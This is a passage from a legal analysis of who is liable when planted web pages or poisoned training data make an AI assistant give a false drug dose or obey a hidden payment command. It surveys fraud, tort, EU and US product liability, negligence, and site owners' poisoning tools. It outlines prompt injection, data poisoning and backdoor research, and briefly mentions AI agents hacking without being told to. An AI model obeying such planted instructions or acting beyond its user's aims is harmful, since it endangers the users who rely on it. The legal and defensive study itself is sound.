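Fraud law avoids most of these difficulties because it concerns deception, whether or not anybody damaged a computer. US wire fraud covers schemes to get money or property through false statements sent over the phone or internet, with a maximum of 20 years in prison in ordinary cases. It fits the payment variant and the fake customer service numbers described earlier. Siva Kumar and colleagues expect prosecutors to add wire fraud to a CFAA charge, but in cases like these it may well be the main charge. In 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged a musician with wire fraud for allegedly using bots to play AI-generated songs billions of times and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. The streaming services' computers were working normally, and the case didn't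 depend on showing otherwise.

Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a false representation counts even if the person submits it to a system that responds without human involvement, which answers the objection that nobody can deceive a machine. But fraud in both countries concerns money or property, so an attacker who posts a false dose out of malice and stands to gain nothing probably hasn't committed fraud.

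An English prosecutor could consider charging that attacker with the false communications offence in the Online Safety Act 2023. It applies to someone who sends or publishes information they know to be false, intending it to cause non-trivial physical or psychological harm to a likely audience. That audience can include people who could foreseeably see the content after someone shares it, but a chatbot's paraphrase may not count as sharing. The maximum sentence is under a year. If the customer dies, the prosecutor could also consider a homicide charge.

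The customer who wants compensation also has better options than hacking law. Under the American Law Institute's second restatement of tort law, a person who knowingly says something false is liable for physical harm if they should realise that somebody is likely to act on it dangerously. English courts have recognised a similar claim since *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), in which a practical joker made a woman ill by falsely telling her that her husband had been badly hurt. In the dosage case the false statement reaches the customer through a model, but the attacker intended it to. These claims don't depend on whether the model was damaged, so they work equally well in versions A and B. To recover the 200,000, the customer still has to find the attacker, and the attacker has to be able to pay.

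Defamation law is the better choice when planted pages attack a reputation. If the pages accuse a named doctor of killing patients and a chatbot repeats the accusation, the doctor can sue whoever wrote the pages, and the writer may also be liable for foreseeable repetition. The time limit for suing is one year in England and in many US states, and it usually runs from first publication. If a chatbot repeats the accusation two years after the page went up, the doctor might have to argue that the chatbot's answer is a new publication. A page that gives a false drug dose doesn't defame anybody, but the drug's maker might claim for malicious falsehood (trade libel in the US) if the page hurt its sales. The maker would normally have to prove that the writer acted with malice.

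### What has happened in court

The clearest punishment so far for planting hidden instructions came from a civil court in Connecticut and did not involve hacking law. In July 2026, a man representing himself in a lawsuit against a medical company filed documents containing instructions, in white 3-point type, for any AI model reading the filing to agree with it. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that someone at the court noticed extra white space on the page. The court doesn't use AI to process filings, so the instructions could not have worked there.

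The judge, Walter Spader Jr., sanctioned him anyway. He reasoned that a filing is addressed to the court and the other side, who are entitled to assume they can see everything in it, and he compared the hidden text to secretly contacting a juror. The man said he had been auditing the court's systems. According to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026), the judge called the man's conduct "serious litigation abuse" and took away his right to file electronically. SC Media says this is believed to be the first such sanction by a US court.

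The judge did not have to find that there was transmission or damage, or even that a computer had read the text, because courts have their own power to punish people who abuse their procedures. Someone who publishes a web page owes its readers no comparable duty, so the decision is a weak precedent for the dosage case, but it shows that a judge may treat hidden text as strong evidence of dishonesty. In 2024, Albert and colleagues found little hacking case law on prompts written in English.

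Lawmakers have lately been more concerned with AI agents that break into computers without anyone telling them to. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over how to hold AI companies liable after several such incidents. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, says he would not use the CFAA as it stands, because prosecutors must prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access. An attacker who plants content has the intent but doesn't access anything, so a law aimed at the companies would change little for the attacker. Khanna proposes to change that by widening "exceeds authorized access" to include making an authorised system act outside its user's aims. This would cover the hidden command in the payment variant, but probably not version B, where the assistant does what its user asked.

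### Site owners who poison their own pages

Some people plant content to protect their work from AI companies that copy it without permission. Their tools vary a lot in how much harm they can do.

Nightshade, which University of Chicago researchers released in 2024, makes barely noticeable changes to an artist's images. A model trained on these images may learn, for example, to draw a cat when asked for a dog. Other site owners use Poison Fountain or a tarpit such as Nepenthes, which is a maze for crawlers. Tracer facts are harmless inventions, like the fake streets that mapmakers used to add. If one turns up elsewhere, it shows that someone has copied the page.

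These tools work less well once developers know about them. In the Chicago team's tests, fewer than 100 Nightshade images could corrupt a leading image model's output for a given prompt. But in 2025 researchers from Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade images with 99.98 per cent accuracy and could remove most of their effect. A crawler can escape a tarpit by limiting how many pages it takes from one site. Ordinary data filters stop much of Poison Fountain's prose, though little of its code.

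Tracer text has to survive in the model as well as in the training data. In a 2024 experiment at Imperial College London, researchers added made-up sentences to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They could detect long sentences repeated 1,000 times moderately well, but not shorter ones repeated 100 times. Software that removes duplicates would delete most of the copies. Even proof of copying may not win a case. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had put fake entries in its directory and caught a competitor that copied four of them. The Supreme Court held that the competitor had not infringed, because copyright didn't protect the listings.

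#### Intent and damage

Under the CFAA, a site owner's purpose matters a great deal. Someone who adds a tracer fact wants to detect copying and has no wish to damage anything. Nightshade's creators say they want to make unlicensed training more expensive so that companies pay for images instead, but the tool does this by making models worse, which a prosecutor could call intended damage. Poison Fountain is in the weakest position because its website announces the aim of damaging AI systems, which is almost the wording of the offence.

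Proving damage would be difficult, since one site's pages rarely change a large model. A tarpit uses up the crawler operator's time and computing power, and courts have treated floods of unwanted email as damage. But those senders targeted their victims, while a tarpit affects only a crawler that keeps requesting pages. In the UK, recklessness is enough and no damage has to result, so a site owner would have a weaker defence in arguing that the pages were only meant as protection.

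Protective text can also be narrowly aimed. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes a report on the security company Tracebit, which placed instructions beside passwords and other secrets in cloud storage. The instructions ask for something AI models refuse to do, which was often enough to make an AI hacking agent stop. Hardly anyone except an intruder would read them, and the worst they do is end the intrusion.

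#### The scraper's own conduct

Scraping a website often doesn't violate US hacking law, though site owners sometimes reply that the scraper is the one breaking the law. A federal appeals court held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that scraping pages open to the public probably isn't access without authorization. Robots.txt is only a request. The scraper may still have broken a contract or infringed copyright. Site owners have a stronger argument under EU copyright law, which lets them reserve their rights in machine-readable form against commercial text and data mining.

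A scraper that breaks the law still has some protection from retaliation. The CFAA exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not private self-defence. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who entered a bedroom in their empty farmhouse. It badly injured a man who had come to steal old jars and bottles, and the court upheld his $30,000 award. False text is far less dangerous than a shotgun, and judges may well be more lenient about a trap that only wastes computing power. It would also help if the site owner had first told crawlers to stay away, so that only those that ignored the request met the trap.

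#### When a bystander is hurt

None of these arguments works against an injured customer, who didn't scrape anything. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), an English gardener set a spring gun to protect his tulips from thieves, without posting a warning. It shot a young man who had climbed the wall to fetch a neighbour's peahen, and the gardener had to pay damages. A site owner whose false dose reaches a patient through a chatbot could face a similar claim, at least in negligence, and would struggle to argue that the injury was unforeseeable.

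Planted content can reach a bystander through several intermediaries. Any developer can download a public dataset like FineWeb, so poison meant for one company's model may end up in another company's model, even if that second company never visited the site. Faulty code is a particular worry because a programmer may copy it from an assistant into software that other people depend on.

A site owner can avoid most of this risk by planting harmless content. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, offers AI Labyrinth, a maze of pages for misbehaving crawlers. Cloudflare says it fills these pages with real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. A site owner who wants a tracer fact, a made-up detail that reveals copying, can invent a village or a minor poet. If a chatbot repeats it, the owner learns that someone copied the page, without the danger that a false drug dose would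 create.

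## Product liability for a model that learned or followed planted content

If the attacker in the dosage case is anonymous or has no money, the customer will seek compensation from the developer and the pharmacy. Because product liability is strict, the customer doesn't have to prove negligence, but they still have to show that the assistant is a defective product and that the defect caused a kind of harm the law covers. A new EU law makes this much easier, while American courts still disagree about whether an AI application is a product.

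### What the EU directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive on defective products. It applies to products that reach the EU market, or first go into use there, after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but neither directive would have covered products launched that day, because the old one covers only earlier products. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date.

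An assistant that the pharmacy launched in 2025 stays under the old law even if it injures someone in 2027, unless someone has substantially modified it since. A substantial modification is generally a change that the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee and that makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. Replacing the underlying model might qualify, but a routine update probably wouldn't.

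Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven at an early stage. It found no progress in the other five, including Spain and Portugal. A customer in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. But national courts have to read existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, and the customer may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

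Northern Ireland has to implement the directive too, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out. The rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers goods and electricity, so it is doubtful whether the Act covers an online assistant.

Software is a product under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The preamble explicitly mentions AI systems and includes software that people use over the internet, but it excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The companies' best argument is therefore that the software worked properly and only the information was wrong.

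They could cite the *KRONE* judgment of 2021, in which the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to an Austrian newspaper. A health column had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and its accuracy was not an inherent characteristic of a printed newspaper.

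An assistant is different because its whole function is to answer questions. In version A, the false dose is part of the software, since training put it into the model's parameters. Version B is closer to *KRONE*, because the false dose is on someone else's page and the software only fetches it. But the European Parliament and Council treat a continuous supply of traffic data as a component of a navigation system. If bad traffic data can make a navigation system defective, bad drug data can presumably make a dosage assistant defective too. No court has ruled on this, but the customer seems to have the better argument in both versions, especially version A.

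The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the pharmacy built its assistant on a model that a university gives away, the pharmacy, not the university, would be liable under the directive for the model's defects. A company that publishes a model for free may not get the exemption, because a supply can be commercial even when nobody pays. Some downloadable models restrict how people may use them, so they may not count as open source.

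### The companies that count as manufacturers

A company is a manufacturer if it makes a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts its own name on it and so presents itself as the maker. A pharmacy chain that commissions an assistant and launches it under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer. The developer is the manufacturer of a component, the model, and is also liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective.

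In version B, the fault may lie in the search tool. A digital service counts as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it, and the pharmacy is liable for such a service if it consented to the integration. The attacker's page is probably not a component. Both companies made it technically possible for the assistant to read the page, but under the preamble that alone is not consent.

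The customer can claim the full 200,000 from any company that is liable, and the companies then divide the loss between themselves. Terms of service can't exclude this liability. If the developer is outside the EU, the customer can also sue its importer or its authorised representative, where it has one.

### Whether the assistant was defective

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, its ability to keep learning after release, and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.

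People are entitled to expect more from a pharmacy's dosage assistant than from a chatbot that writes limericks. A notice that answers may be wrong won't protect the pharmacy from liability, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The European Parliament and Council also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. A security weakness can itself be a defect.

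The companies would reply that nobody can expect a language model to be right every time, and that human pharmacists make mistakes too. This is a fair point about scattered errors, but it is less convincing in version A, where the model has learned the false dose and may give it to anyone who asks about the drug. Judges can also treat a product as defective because another from the same production series was, so after one customer won, the next would have a much easier case.

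The result in version B depends on which sources the assistant found. If it found the correct dose on the drug maker's website but used a page on an unknown domain instead, it was plainly less safe than customers could expect. If the attacker had broken into a medicines regulator's site and changed the dose there, a careful pharmacist might have made the same mistake, so the customer would find it much harder to prove a defect.

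### Why the payment variant fails

The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The customer's overdose is a personal injury, so compensation includes the hospital bill and lost income. It also includes pain and suffering if national law allows it.

The victim in the payment variant lost only money, and the European Parliament and Council state that pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. The bank's records accurately show a payment that took place, which undercuts any argument that the payment corrupted the victim's account data. The victim therefore has to rely on contract, fraud or some other national law. A victim whose assistant obeyed a hidden command to delete family photographs would have a product liability claim, at least for the cost of recovering them.

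### Proving the claim

The customer has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone planted content. If the court accepts that an assistant is defective when it gives a dangerous dose, the customer needs a record of the answer and medical evidence of the overdose. In an earlier example, 10 of 20 models gave the false dose even without the planted pages. That would defeat a claim against the attacker but barely weaken one against the manufacturer, because the assistant was just as unsafe whatever caused its error.

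A court may still want to know what was wrong inside the system, particularly if the companies argue that this was an isolated mistake. Under the directive, once the customer has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This can include documents that the defendant has to create by compiling information it already holds. The court could probably order the defendant to list every training page that mentions the drug and the false dose, but probably not to retrain the model without those pages, since that is a new experiment.

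If a defendant refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it may not help if the pharmacy has already deleted its logs under a normal 30-day policy. But if the law required the assistant to keep logs and it could not, the court also presumes that it was defective.

The same presumption applies when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have protection against data poisoning. Once that duty is in force, a customer injured by a high-risk system in version A could rely on a breach to invoke the presumption.

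Article 10 contains a further presumption for technically complex cases. It applies if the customer faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, despite disclosure, and shows that the defect or link is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the customer does not have to explain how the model works. The presumption matters most in countries whose courts normally require near certainty, and less where courts already require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption easier to obtain.

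The companies can rebut any of these presumptions. In version B, for instance, the pharmacy might produce a complete log showing that the assistant gave the correct dose and the customer misread it.

### The defences and the attacker's part

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product's release. In version A, the planted pages were already in the training data, so the defence fails on the facts. The pharmacy can't use it in version B either, even if the attacker published the pages months after the launch. Article 11 removes the defence when the defect comes from software, a connected service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and an assistant remains within a company's control as long as the company can update it.

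The companies might instead try the state-of-the-art defence. They would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What their own engineers knew doesn't matter. Researchers have been publishing on data poisoning for years, so the companies can't call the danger unknown. They could still argue that no test would have found the defect in this model. For example, Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored about the same as a clean model on ordinary tests.

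European courts disagreed about this kind of argument in cases on infected blood. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court in London rejected the defence for blood that carried hepatitis C because the risk was known, even though nobody could detect the virus in an individual bag. Two years earlier, a court in Amsterdam had accepted the defence for blood that carried HIV because the donor's infection was too recent for a test to find.

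In version A, the developer's defence would fail under the London approach but might succeed under the Amsterdam approach. Neither approach would help the developer much in version B, because anyone could have discovered the weakness by showing the assistant a false page and asking it a question. The outcome also depends on the customer's location, since Finland excludes the defence altogether, according to Reed Smith.

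Under Article 13 of the EU Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced because a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the damage. The directive gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, which describes a hidden command well and planted training data fairly well. The rule helps customers only once they have established a defect, so manufacturers will put most of their effort into denying that there was one.

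The customer's own carelessness can reduce the award, and a court might well reduce it if the correct maximum dose was printed on the box. But the pharmacy would have to explain why customers should have checked the box when it offered them an assistant for dosage questions.

### When an American court treats an AI application as a product

US product liability is mostly state law, and its standard definitions are about physical objects. The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, who had become dependent on the app's chatbots, died by suicide. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service.

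The judge noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or information as products. Earlier courts had declined to treat Dungeons & Dragons books as products, or a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when it allegedly distracted a driver, because the complaint was about how the app worked. Garcia objected to some things the chatbots had said and to the design of the chatbot app, which did not check users' ages and made the chatbots imitate human mannerisms. The judge held that the chatbot app was a product insofar as her claims arose from its design rather than from the ideas or expressions in it.

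That distinction is a problem for the customer in the dosage case, who was hurt by a false statement. They would have to blame the design, for example by arguing that the assistant never checked its answers against a drug reference. Garcia's lawyers could describe a missing age check without mentioning any message, but the missing check against a drug reference matters only because the content was wrong. A judge could therefore see the customer's claim as one about information.

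Garcia's claim against Google shows how a developer can be liable for another company's application. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially helped build it into a product that became defective as a result. The judge let the claim proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and specialised computing services. In version A, the customer could use the first rule, because the model itself has learned the false dose. In version B, the model may be sound and the pharmacy's search tool at fault, so the customer would have to show that the developer helped connect the two.

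The ruling has limited weight. The judge assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and she refused to let the defendants appeal early, as the National Law Review notes. The case settled before any decision on the merits, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). Chambers' practitioner guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a wider trend of judges looking at how software functions, which began with social media cases.

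AI companies are still fighting that trend. In its response to three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google makes a narrower argument in a suit over a man's suicide, which Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) summarises as a claim that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable for product liability.

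Other recent rulings have been procedural. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of a group of California suits against OpenAI (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*), twelve by the National Law Review's count. Two months later, a federal judge let a family's suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a related state case, according to The Answer San Diego (*OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Neither ruling settled whether ChatGPT is a product.

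In the suit most like the dosage case, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He doesn't appear to blame planted content, but his case could show how a court handles a chatbot's medical mistakes.

### Three kinds of defect

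If the assistant is a product, the customer still has to show what kind of defect it had. American courts recognise three.

| Kind of defect | What the customer must show | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | Arguable, because the planted pages contaminated the model | Weak, because the model is as the developer intended |
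| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Better data filters, or a check of each dose against a drug reference | Searching only approved medical sources, or the same check |
| Warning | Reasonable warnings or instructions would have reduced a foreseeable risk | A warning not to rely on the assistant for doses | The same, or a clear display of the source |

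The customer would most like to claim a manufacturing defect, because how careful the developer was doesn't matter to that claim. The developer would argue that it meant to train on the open web, including the planted pages, and that the model came out as designed. It would also argue that a manufacturing defect normally affects only a few items, while every copy of this model is the same. The customer could answer that a manufacturing defect can affect a whole batch, as when tinned soup is contaminated.

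In a design defect claim, courts ask whether the company should have built the assistant differently, which is close to asking whether it took reasonable care. Courts in some states ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, a test more favorable to the customer. Under either test, the check against a drug reference is a strong argument. The check is inexpensive, works the same way in both versions, and doesn't require anyone to find the planted pages.

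Failure to warn is the weakest basis for a claim, since most assistants already carry a notice that they make mistakes. But the notice doesn't necessarily protect the developer from a claim that the design was defective, because American courts often expect a maker to remove a danger when it reasonably can, not just warn about it.

### Contaminated ingredients and tampered bottles

Version A resembles a case in which someone contaminates an ingredient before the maker uses it. In 2007 and 2008, patients in the US fell ill and some died after receiving heparin, a blood thinner. Somebody in the Chinese supply chain had apparently added a cheap substitute. In 2011 a Chicago jury awarded $625,000 to one patient's family, to be paid by the drug company Baxter and its supplier. Baxter had sold the drug, but it hadn't added the contaminant and wouldn't have found it with the standard purity tests.

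In both cases, a stranger corrupts the raw material, the maker's routine tests miss it, and the finished product carries the fault to everyone who uses it. The comparison is weaker on what the maker asked for, because Baxter ordered pure heparin, whereas a developer that copies billions of web pages knows that many of them are wrong. This weakens the claim that the model departs from its design, but it hardly excuses the developer.

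The best-known case on tampering after sale is *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988). A woman in New York died after taking Tylenol capsules that a stranger had filled with cyanide after they left the factory. The danger was well known, because seven people in the Chicago area had died the same way in 1982. A federal court still ruled for the manufacturer, which had used three tamper-resistant features. The law did not require it to make a tamper-proof bottle.

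A developer can't easily rely on *Elsroth* in version A, because the attacker acted before there was a finished product to tamper with. Version B looks more like *Elsroth*, because the model was sound when the developer released it and a stranger's later act made it dangerous. But the pharmacy's assistant retrieved the attacker's page itself, whereas the Tylenol killer had to get past the packaging.

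*Elsroth* also gives less protection than companies might hope. The manufacturer won because its packaging was good by the standards of the time and nobody had shown that a better design was practical. A pharmacy whose assistant took doses from any website in its search results would have trouble making the same defense. If the pharmacy had limited the assistant to a licensed drug database and an attacker had broken into that database, *Elsroth* would be a much better precedent for the pharmacy.

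The timing is also less clear than with capsules, because a bottle leaves the factory once, while a developer may update an online model every few weeks. If a developer releases an update that doesn't address an attack researchers have already described, the customer can argue that the update was defective when it was released.

### A book or a chart

Two groups of American cases deal with products that gave people wrong information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* picked and ate wild mushrooms, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. The court worried that strict liability would discourage people from publishing.

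Courts have treated aviation charts differently. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the same court upheld a finding that an approach chart for Las Vegas was defective. Its figures were correct, but it showed two views of the approach at different scales, which could mislead a pilot.

*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) is closer to the dosage case. Jeppesen had made a chart from a landing procedure designed by the US government, and the claimants said the procedure itself was faulty. The Ninth Circuit held that Jeppesen could be strictly liable for its chart even though the mistake came from the government. A developer could therefore find it hard to escape liability by arguing that the false dose came from somebody else's page.

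In *Winter*, the court explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. It added that software might be treated like the chart if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. The court made this remark in passing, but it helps the customer's case. The customer asked for one number, intended to act on it at once and had no practical way to judge it, much like a pilot reading an altitude off a chart. A general chatbot's essay on the history of painkillers is more like the encyclopedia.

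The distinction is blurry, because the mushroom pickers also used their book as a tool, to decide what was safe to eat. An assistant looks more like a service than a chart does, because it composes a new answer each time, while every pilot who buys a chart gets the same one. This argument is weaker in version A, because the model may give the same false dose to many customers.

The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output because users have a right to receive it. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. Another court could decide otherwise, but the argument would be weak if a pharmacy's own assistant gave a wrong dose.

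### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle by statute whether AI is a product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to the announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. It would also let people bring product liability claims under federal law when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

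According to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*, the bill would make developers liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The customer would no longer have to argue that the AI system is a product, but would still have to prove the defect. A pharmacy that had only added its name and a few instructions might not have modified the system enough to be liable, even though the EU directive would probably treat the pharmacy as a manufacturer.

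WTFVote's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, showed no action on the bill by June 2026 beyond its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day the senators introduced it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in October 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI. But the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

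## Negligence when a criminal's act comes before the harm

If an American court decides that the assistant in the dosage case is not a product, the customer will have to rely mainly on negligence. Ramakrishnan calls it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. The customer must prove that a company owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury, while the company will blame the attacker at each step.

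### The duty to guard against someone else's crime

Companies owe a duty of care when their own activities foreseeably endanger people, but they usually have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The developer will therefore argue that it only failed to stop the attacker.

In *Dittman v. UPMC* (Baer, 2018), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected a similar argument. According to the complaint, criminals had stolen the personal and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and used them to file false tax returns. UPMC argued that it had only possessed the data and the criminals had created the danger. But UPMC had required its employees to supply the data and had stored it on a computer connected to the internet, allegedly without adequate firewalls or encryption. The court held that this conduct was itself risky, so UPMC owed its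 employees reasonable care.

The court decided only whether the case could go ahead, and it assumed that the employees' allegations were true. Ropes & Gray's *Pennsylvania High Court Decision Data Breach Increases Litigation Risk Companies Personal Data* (2019) calls it the first state supreme court decision to recognise such a duty formally, so courts elsewhere may disagree. Still, the reasoning suits the dosage case, because the developer and the pharmacy both took active steps. The developer collected the pages, trained a model on them and sold access to it, and the pharmacy invited customers to ask about doses.

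The developer's duty depends on whether it should have foreseen danger to people who ask about doses. The attacker's motive makes little difference, whether it is to hurt patients or only to spoil an AI company's data.

Judges can also refuse to recognise a duty for reasons of policy. American courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may need to dismiss many claims over the misuse of AI models early, so that fear of liability doesn't lead developers to withhold widely useful abilities, though he says he is not arguing for minimal liability. The worry about losing useful abilities is weaker for planted content, because the customer used the assistant for its intended purpose and nobody benefits from a false dose.

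### When a crime ends the company's liability

A careless company can escape liability if a later crime counts as a superseding cause. Baer quotes the usual American rule from section 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Someone else's deliberate crime normally ends the defendant's liability, even if the defendant's carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity. The defendant can still be liable if it realised, or should have realised, that it was likely to create such an opportunity and that someone might take it.

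The exception makes sense because some precautions exist only to prevent crime. If a security guard falls asleep and a burglar breaks in, the burglar's crime doesn't excuse the guard. In *Dittman*, weak computer security was careless because someone might steal the data, so the theft did not end UPMC's liability.

In two cases about fires in neglected buildings, the owner's liability depended largely on what the owner should have expected. In *Ford v. Jeffries* (1977), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania let a neighbour's claim go ahead because the building was so dilapidated that it gave people an opportunity to commit a crime there. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish case that English courts also follow, young people broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords ruled for the owner, which had not known about earlier break-ins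 and fires. An English court would probably be less willing than a Pennsylvania court to hold a company responsible for an attacker's crime, unless the company had been warned.

A superseding cause also has to come after the defendant's carelessness, and the crime in version A comes before it. The developer is like a water company that pumps from a well someone has already poisoned, where the dispute is about whether the company should have tested the water. The developer can still argue that the crime was unforeseeable, but not that a later crime interrupted the consequences of its mistake.

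In version B, the crime may come after the model's release, so the rule could help the developer. The rule is less useful to the pharmacy, because its software fetched the page and passed on the dose after the attacker had acted.

### Whether research has made planting foreseeable

The customer has to show that planting was foreseeable, meaning likely enough for a careful company to prepare for it. Under Baer, which follows an earlier Pennsylvania case on this point, a crime isn't foreseeable just because someone could have imagined it.

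Foreseeability is fairly easy to show when an assistant retrieves the planted content from the web. Researchers have found thousands of hidden instructions on live web pages, Google has reported an increase in malicious ones, and scammers have used chatbots to spread fake telephone numbers. A company that connected an assistant to the open web in 2026 would have difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen a hostile page.

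The training route is less clear. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could get material into large training sets, and Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that 250 documents could be enough to plant a backdoor. But nobody has publicly traced a physical injury to poisoned training data in a commercial model. A developer could argue that researchers had shown only that an attack was possible, without showing that it was likely. That defence would be reasonable for a model trained in 2022, but it is much weaker for one trained in late 2026, when services such as Poison Fountain openly supply corrupted pages.

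The customer can also argue that the web contains plenty of honest mistakes about drugs, so a company that lets a model answer questions about doses should check the answers even if it has never heard of data poisoning. A check that catches an honest mistake will catch a planted one too. The attacker's crime then matters less, because it caused the same kind of harm the company should already have been guarding against.

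### How much care is worth its cost

American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. If the precaution only reduces the risk, B should be compared with the expected harm the precaution avoids.

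These figures are invented. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that planted pages will make the pharmacy's assistant give a false dose, and that 50 customers would then lose 200,000 each. The total loss would be 10 million, and the expected harm is 2 per cent of that, or 200,000 a year. The table treats each precaution as if it were the only one taken.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly risk with it | Expected harm avoided | Careless to leave it out? |
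|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review every web source | 5,000,000 | 0.2% | 180,000 | No |
| Software screens pages that state drug doses | 60,000 | 1% | 100,000 | Yes |
| Software checks each answer against a drug reference | 30,000 | 0.2% | 180,000 | Yes |

Checking against a drug reference is the best value. Once the pharmacy does this, the expected harm is only 20,000 a year. Screening might halve that, but it would cost 60,000 to avoid 10,000 of harm, so the pharmacy would no longer be careless to skip screening.

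The answer changes if the developer supplies the same model to 100 pharmacy chains of this size. One poisoned model could injure 5,000 people and cause losses of 1 billion. Even if every chain checked the model's answers, the expected harm would be 2 million a year. Screening would cost 60,000 and avoid about half of that harm. A developer therefore can't decide how carefully to screen its data by looking at only one customer's service.

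In a real case, nobody would know these probabilities with much confidence. The burden also includes the accurate pages a filter throws away and the useful answers a cautious assistant refuses to give. Juries rarely do the arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

### What a court could use as the standard

#### The FTC and SQL injection

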